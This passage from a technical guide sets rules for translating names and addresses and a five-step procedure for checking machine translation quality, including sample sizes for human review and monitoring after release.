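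- If the reader's language has an established form of the name, the output must use it.
- If there are several established forms, any of them is correct unless the office has chosen one, as NHK has for the Senkaku Islands.
- If there is none, the reader must be able to tell who or what the name refers to. When the script changes, the original spelling should stand beside the new one.
- House numbers and postcodes must match the source exactly.
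- An address counts as one item, and one wrong part makes the whole address wrong.

This extended rule is a matter of judgment, so an office should try it on a few dozen names before relying on it. If two reviewers disagree about a name, they should record the decision and add the accepted form to the list that the automatic checks use.

### The procedure in order

For texts that people don't have to read in full, a developer can combine scores, automatic checks and human review in five steps.

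1. Score each version automatically, and drop those that are clearly worse overall unless they handle names better. Comparisons with human ratings support trusting large differences between versions of one system. The exception for names is a judgment, based on cases in which the system with the best BLEU score was not the best at names.

2. Run the automatic checks for names and addresses on every segment, and send each mismatch to a reviewer. An exact comparison is certain to catch a changed digit if the program has found the right number in both texts. The choice of lists and map services is a judgment.

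3. Have bilingual reviewers check a sample of names against the source, including names that passed the automatic checks. Evidence on missed errors supports allowing enough time, planting errors and having a second person read the sample. How many rare names to include is a judgment about where errors would do most harm.

4. Compare the result with a limit set before the review began. The sample sizes follow from the mathematics, but the limit itself is a judgment about acceptable harm.

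5. Keep checking after release. This step rests mainly on judgment, supported by cases such as NHK's subtitles.

The limit in the fourth step can also lead the developer to reject a good system. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of names are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. If the developer releases a system only when reviewers find no errors in 373 names, a system with 0.1% of names wrong will fail about 26% of the time. Checking 592 names and allowing one error gives the same protection against a bad system, but the good one fails only about 8% of the time. At 20 seconds per name, the larger sample takes a little over three hours. If the system fails, the developer should correct it and draw a new sample, because rechecking the old one would show only whether the known errors are gone.

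After release, checking 30 different names a week gives 390 in three months, slightly more than the 373 needed to detect a 1% error rate with the same reviewers. The count has to start again whenever the developer changes the system. Each update should also pass a test of all the names that earlier versions got wrong. Complaints from recipients can reveal further errors, but they don't measure the error rate, because someone whose letter went to another house may not know it was sent.
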